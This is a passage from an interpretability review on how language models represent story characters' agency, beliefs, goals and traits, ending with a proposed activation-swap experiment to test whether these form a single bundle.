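| Llama, event features | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| Llama, world features | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Llama's stories normally scored 4.05 for agency, so losing 2.38 points brought them to about the level of its explanations, which scored 1.78. For example, when prompted for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about someone swerving to avoid a car and falling off. Without the agency features, it wrote general advice on bicycle repair. Without the event features, it still wrote about a boy with a flat tyre who wants to go to the park, but little happened.

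Removing the agency features lowered all three scores, and it lowered the event score more than removing the event features did, so the groups do not control the scores separately. Part of the reason may be that Liu and colleagues grouped features by their highest correlation, which gives only a rough idea of a feature's role. In Llama, the agency group's activity had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency score and 0.73 with the event score. It may also be hard to narrate events without characters for them to happen to.

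The feature labels need more caution. They are short descriptions from a public collection, written automatically by language models. If they were accurate, it should be possible to tell a feature's group from its description. Liu and colleagues tested this with two classifiers, which scored 0.47 to 0.58 on a measure where guessing gives 0.33. Some descriptions fit, such as one about personal growth and emotional experiences for a feature in the agency group. Others describe only punctuation. In Gemma, three features with nearly identical descriptions about punctuation at the ends of sentences were in three different groups.

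The removal experiments don't depend on these labels, because Liu and colleagues chose and grouped the features by their activity. But the experiments don't show that a feature represents agency as a reader would understand it. For example, features for sentence endings might matter because stories tend to have shorter sentences than explanations, so removing these features could push the model towards the style of an explanation.

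Removing all the selected features also made the models worse at choosing the right ending for a short English story. Accuracy fell 9.1 percentage points more in Gemma, and 6.4 more in Llama, than when the same number of random features were removed. On science questions, which don't require following characters, removing the selected features did no more harm than removing random ones. This fits the idea that the features help with stories in particular.

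None of this links agency to a particular character, because the score covers a whole text. A story in which Anna acts and Ben only watches can score as high as one in which both act. To test whether the features represent each character's agency separately, researchers could remove them only at the words about Anna and see whether she becomes passive while Ben still acts.

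## Whether a character's beliefs and goals form one bundle

Researchers have mostly studied characters' beliefs, goals, traits and emotions one at a time, in different models and on different texts. An experiment that only finds where a model represents Anna's belief about her keys can't show whether the model connects that belief to her wish to drive home. The main reason to expect a connection is an argument about what predicting text requires.

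### Why prediction might favour bundles

Jacob Andreas's argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* starts from the people who write the text. A writer's beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ produce an intention $I$, which produces an utterance $U$. A language model sees only the utterances, whose probabilities are

$$p(U)=\sum_{B,D,I} p(U\mid I)\;p(I\mid B,D)\;p(B,D)$$

A model can predict the next words better if it infers the beliefs and desires that probably produced the text. Suppose a text begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe rutabagas are sentient, but a good continuation depends on what else such a person would believe.

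Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both, even where they conflict. Each article lists ten propositions its author believes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 articles without saying who wrote them. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. This is about the best possible score if each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. In that case, one in 16 of the authors who believe both sets would by chance draw their first five propositions from the same set, making them indistinguishable at that point from authors who believe only that set.

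When the network started from the average activation for one type of author, it wrote that type's propositions 89% of the time. A single state therefore controlled many beliefs at once, which is a simple kind of bundle. The bundle was useful because an author who holds one belief in a set also holds the others.

Anna's belief and goal don't go together in this way, since we can't infer where she thinks her keys are from the fact that she wants to drive home. We need both facts to predict which container she will open, but a model could store them separately and combine them only when it makes that prediction. The encyclopedia is therefore a better argument for bundling facts that usually go together, such as being a physicist and having correct beliefs about falling objects, than for bundling the arbitrary facts of a story.

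Andreas extends the claim from authors to other people mentioned in a text. In one example, GPT-3 continued a story in which Lou leaves a lunchbox in the freezer at work. It wrote that Syd, who has forgotten to bring lunch, eats Lou's and replaces the food so that Lou won't notice. Syd's plan makes sense only given Syd's hunger and what Lou would otherwise find out. But this is one sample of the model's writing and provides no evidence about its activations.

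The evidence from larger models comes from three studies. One found a single unit in a network trained on product reviews that tracked whether the reviewer's opinion was favourable. Another read and edited a model's representations of the states of objects such as beakers. The third raised the share of GPT-3's answers that were truthful from 38% to 58% by describing the person answering as careful and honest. Andreas treats these as evidence about intentions, beliefs and desires respectively, and says that they show only narrow slices of an agent's state. No study measured two of these states in the same agent, so the studies don't show that a model represents them as one bundle.

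### Mental files

Philosophers and psychologists have a similar idea about people. In *Mental Files* (2012), the philosopher François Recanati argues that we think about an individual through a mental file that holds our information about that individual. A file is about Anna because of how we came into contact with her, not because its contents fit her, so it can contain mistakes. Someone who doesn't realise that Anna is the new neighbour has two files on her, and connects them on finding out.

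The psychologists Josef Perner, Markus Huemer and Brian Leahy used this idea in *Mental Files and Belief* (2015) to explain how children come to understand false beliefs. In their account, a child who follows the keys story has an ordinary file on the keys, which records that they are in the bag, and a second file, indexed to Anna, which records that they are in the drawer. The child has to understand that both files are about the same keys. This could explain why children start to pass false-belief tests at around four, when they also start to accept that one thing can have two names.

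On this account, the file on Anna would hold her wish to drive home, but her belief about the keys is stored elsewhere. Only the index to Anna connects the two facts. This is closer to what Prakash and colleagues found in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which marks the word for a drink with both a character and a container, than to a single record of everything about a person. A bundle in a language model might therefore be a set of facts stored in different places under one index.

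### Five tests

The table turns the idea of a bundle into five tests on the keys story, with an added trait: Anna is impatient.

| Test | What we would expect if the model has a bundle for Anna |
|---|---|
| Shared index | The mark that links the believed location to Anna also links her goal and her impatience to her |
| Joint movement | Exchanging Anna's mark with Ben's exchanges their beliefs, goals and traits |
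| Belief to action | Changing only her belief changes which container she opens, in a way that depends on her goal |
| Stability | Her states remain linked after a long gap, and when the text calls her "she" or uses a nickname |
| Separation | At a word that concerns both Anna and Ben, the model keeps their states distinct |

A model could store separate facts about Anna, all with the same tag, and still pass the tests of whether her beliefs and goals share an index and move together. Passing therefore wouldn't establish that they form one bundle, though failing would count against it.

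### A shared index

The best evidence for a single index per character comes from the grid of cells that Dai and colleagues found, in which a character keeps the same entity index across several relations. They could still predict the indices with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 in 13 patterns of text where characters had different and incomplete sets of relations, so the grid doesn't depend on every character having the same list of facts.

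Steele and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied both an object and the context in which a statement about it holds, such as reality or a painting. The sum of an object component and a context component accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation in the activations they compared, and the two components were nearly at right angles. If models represent characters the same way, "Anna" and "believes" would have separate components, and the one for Anna could also combine with one for "wants". But the experiment used objects such as cups, not people with beliefs.

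Other results suggest that models index some states differently. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on who was speaking, and the trait slots in Qwen3-32B depended on whom the text had described most recently. A model might therefore find Anna's belief through her place in the story but her anger through her role in the conversation. Dai and colleagues' directions also transferred unevenly from one subject to another.

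The missing experiment would use one story that gives Anna and Ben each a belief, a goal and a trait. Researchers would find the direction in the model's activations that distinguishes the two characters at the words for their traits, then check whether it also distinguishes them at the words for their beliefs and goals. They would also have to vary which character comes first.

### Moving the index

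Experiments that swap marks have moved only one kind of fact at a time. Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the countries of two people, and Dai and colleagues shifted a question from one character to the next while keeping the relation the same. In both cases, the index controlled the answer. No published study appears to have exchanged two characters' marks and then checked their beliefs, goals and traits together.

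Swapping the mark at "Anna" is a better test than swapping it at "drawer", because it should affect every fact that the model finds through her name. A swap at "drawer" would affect only the fact stored there.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that models look up bound facts by the words in the question as well as by order. So if a swap of ordering IDs moved Anna's trait but not her goal, that might not be evidence against a bundle, because the model could have found the goal by matching the word "Anna". Researchers would need to swap the order information and the name information separately, and then together. They would also need to test the mark on names they hadn't used to estimate it, as Li and Webb did.

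### From belief to action

Beliefs and goals explain actions in combination, so a bundle of them should help predict actions as well as move as a unit. Steering along the direction that Zhu and colleagues found with belief questions also improved the models' predictions of actions that follow from false beliefs. Directions trained on the action task itself did only slightly better, with an accuracy of 0.41 against 0.40 in Mistral-7B and 0.60 against 0.57 in DeepSeek-7B. This similarity is the strongest sign in their data that the belief and action tasks share a representation.

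However, the shared representation may be very general, since the same direction was used for every story, whatever the character believed. Steele and colleagues did swap the content of a belief, but they state that they didn't test action prediction.

Two results from a sorting task, which is not a story about belief, suggest that changing a character's belief may not change the character's actions. When Steele and colleagues swapped a reported colour in Qwen2.5-3B, the conclusion that followed from the colour did not change. The subspaces for the report and the conclusion were also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.11, where 1 would mean that they coincide.

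*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play? (2026)* examined models' own beliefs about hidden information in games they were playing. The experimenters steered a model's internal belief towards the truth and compared its moves with those it made when the corresponding fact held. The effect of steering was weak and unreliable, and for gpt-oss-20B in a version of poker, agreement was only about 50%, the level expected by chance. Models might handle a character's beliefs better, because continuing a story involves predicting what characters do next, but this hasn't been shown.

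### Distance, pronouns and nicknames

A stable representation of Anna should persist through several pages in which she doesn't appear. Dai and colleagues report that their grid persisted when they varied the distance between references to a character. Steele and colleagues found much less stability at later mentions. Their texts described two objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. When a text mentioned the target object again, a probe could read its colours only seven to nine percentage points more accurately than those of the other object. This difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

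The two results are compatible if the model marks facts where the text first states them and doesn't carry them forward. Dai and colleagues read the indices at the words for the attributes, whereas Steele and colleagues looked for the attributes at a later mention of the object. A model could still answer correctly after a long gap by retrieving the fact from where it was first stated.

After first naming a character such as Anna, a story usually calls her "she". *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) examines how models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families predict the next pronoun in sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which can continue with "her" or "them". Some attention heads link "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary". These heads could carry Anna's index to "she", but because the study was about predicting the next pronoun, it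 doesn't show whether beliefs or goals also become available at the pronoun.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, found that models may not even keep a person bound to their pronoun. In a typical text, a technician goes by "they", the next sentence describes a customer who goes by "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. Trinley and colleagues compared three influences: the pronoun bound to the technician, the most recent pronoun, and the stereotype that technicians are men. Swapping the subspace corresponding to any of these could change the model's answer.

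In a combination of the three influences used to reproduce the behaviour of ten models, leaving out binding made little difference. The similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match, fell by at most 0.024 and sometimes rose. Binding alone scored between 0.70 and 0.98 on the same measure, so the small change doesn't show that binding was absent. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one attention head that copied the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, so the correct information was available but had been overridden. A bundle of a character's beliefs and goals could exist in the activations and be overridden in the same way.

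Nicknames are a harder test, because the text has to establish that two names belong to one person. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined whether mentions such as "Obama" and "Barack Obama" form a cluster in a model's activations, and found that information about identity occupies a small subspace in the early layers. But a model can learn the Obama connection in training. If a story says that Anna's colleagues call her Red, the model has to make the connection from that sentence alone.

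Combining a character's beliefs and goals could be especially difficult when a story reveals late that two names refer to the same person. Suppose a story says that Red wants to drive home and that Anna left her keys in the drawer, then reveals that Red is Anna. In Recanati's account, a reader would link the mental files for Red and Anna. A transformer can't revise its representations of the earlier mentions of Red, so it has to record the link at the revelation or later and use it when answering a question, much as Oh and Demberg found for swapped boxes.

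To test this, researchers could change Anna's goal or belief inside the model, then ask about her by her nickname, Red. They could also check whether the model accounts for what other characters know. If Ben has never heard the nickname, he can believe that Anna has the keys without believing that Red does. Steele and colleagues note that their own experiments never swapped one name for another name of the same thing.

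### Two characters at one word

After the sentence "Anna and Ben both go to get the keys", Anna should go to the drawer and Ben to the bag, because that is where each believes the keys are. A model that combined the two characters' states at "both" or "keys" might predict that they go to the same place.

Bogdan and Lindsey found evidence on each side. Qwen3-32B kept the traits of the current and preceding characters in distinct slots, but it didn't use the second slot to recall who had which trait. Open-weight models often failed when two characters' facts had to share a word, though some newer closed models mostly succeeded. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the two slots could help a model hold two perspectives at once, for example in deception, but they tested only traits, not beliefs.

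Plural pronouns make the problem harder to avoid because "they" refers to at least two people at a single token. Dang and colleagues found heads that detect when two names form a group and pass this information to the heads that choose the pronoun. The models preferred plural pronouns more for similar entities, such as Mary and her sister, than for dissimilar ones, such as Mary and her bike. It is unknown how the members' beliefs stay separate in such a group. A direct test would change Anna's belief at a sentence where "they" refers to Anna and Ben, then check that the prediction for Ben stays the same.

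### Stored or assembled

Many of these results suggest that models look facts up when they need them. A defender of bundles could still argue that a bundle doesn't have to be stored in one place. If Anna's belief and goal have the same index, and the model fetches both whenever it predicts what she will do, then changing either will affect the prediction, and the model will behave as if it had a single representation of her.

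This reply has some force. Under Andreas's definition, a representation of an agent's state must affect the model's output in the same way that the agent's beliefs and desires affect the agent's words, which doesn't require the parts to be stored together. Assembling them on demand also suits transformers, which process a story before they reach the question.

An assembled bundle would be less dependable, however, because the model has to assemble it again for each prediction. It could retrieve the drawer correctly when asked what Anna thinks but not when asked what she will do. Steele and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the split between reported colours and conclusions, in which the two computations read the same colour from its source through different features. If most predictions about a character were split in this way, there would be little reason to speak of even an assembled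 bundle.

The difference between an assembled bundle and tagged facts therefore lies in how the model uses the facts together. Suppose $b$ is $+1$ if Anna believes the keys are in the drawer and $-1$ if she believes they are in the bag, and $g$ is $+1$ if she wants the keys and $-1$ if she wants to avoid them. The model's preference for having her open the drawer is

$$L=\log\frac{P(\text{drawer})}{P(\text{bag})}=\mu+\beta b+\gamma g+\delta\, b\,g$$

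The constant $\mu$ is a general preference for one of the words. If belief and goal affect the answer independently, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can be large, but $\delta$ will be close to zero. A model that combines them will have a large $\delta$, because a character who believes the keys are in the drawer has a reason to open it if she wants them and a reason not to if she wants to avoid them.

### An experiment that could decide

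Researchers could run this experiment on an open-weight model with existing tools. The experiment adds biscuits to both the drawer and the bag, so Anna always has a reason to open one of them. In one version she wants to drive home and needs her keys. In the other she has promised to stay the night, and she wants a biscuit but doesn't want to see her keys. Ben is cheerful and wants to cook dinner, so he also has a trait and a goal.

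| What Anna believes | Opens if she wants the keys | Opens if she wants to avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in the drawer | Drawer | Bag |
| Keys in the bag | Bag | Drawer |

The model first has to answer all four versions correctly, with the order of the characters and containers varied. The researchers then look for the subspace that holds Anna's belief. For this they use only the question "Where does Anna think the keys are?" and swaps from a story in which she watches Ben move them. Because they never train on questions about actions, any effect on what Anna does is unlikely to be an artifact of the search.

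The next step is to apply the swap to new names and ask which container Anna opens. Suppose that before the swap, $L$ was $+3$ when she wanted the keys and $-3$ when she wanted to avoid them. If the swap changes a belief that the model combines with her goal, the values should become about $-3$ and $+3$. If it only makes the word "bag" more likely, both should fall, for example to $-1$ and $-7$. The model would then predict that Anna opens the bag under either goal, and if the test had included only the goal of getting the keys, the change from $+3$ to $-1$ would have looked like a success.

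To test whether the bundle is stored or assembled, the researchers make the swap in two places. One is the passage in which Ben moves the keys and Anna does or doesn't see it. The other is a later sentence, "Anna comes back into the room", which mentions neither the keys nor her goal. For the later swap, they also block attention from the question to anything before that sentence, so the model can't look up the original facts.

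| Result | Separate tagged facts | Assembled bundle | Stored bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about Anna's belief after a swap at the move | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Container she opens after the same swap | Stays the same | Changes, in opposite directions for the two goals | Changes, in opposite directions for the two goals |
| Container she opens after a swap at the later sentence, with earlier text blocked | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | Changes, in opposite directions for the two goals |
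| Ben's belief | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A further swap would exchange Anna's index with Ben's, using a vector estimated only from questions about traits. If the model has either kind of bundle, Anna should become cheerful, want to cook dinner and believe that the keys are in the bag. If each kind of fact has its own tag, only her traits should change. Separate facts that share a common tag would give the same result as a bundle, so the swap of a single belief is the more important part of the experiment.

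An unchanged action would not by itself show that the facts are separate, because the subspace might have missed part of Anna's belief or the model might hold a second copy elsewhere. To check, the researchers could swap the whole activations at the same words. If this swap changed the action but the subspace swap did not, the model would be using different information to report Anna's belief and to predict what she does. If neither swap changed the action, the relevant information would probably be at other words, and the researchers would have to repeat the experiment there.
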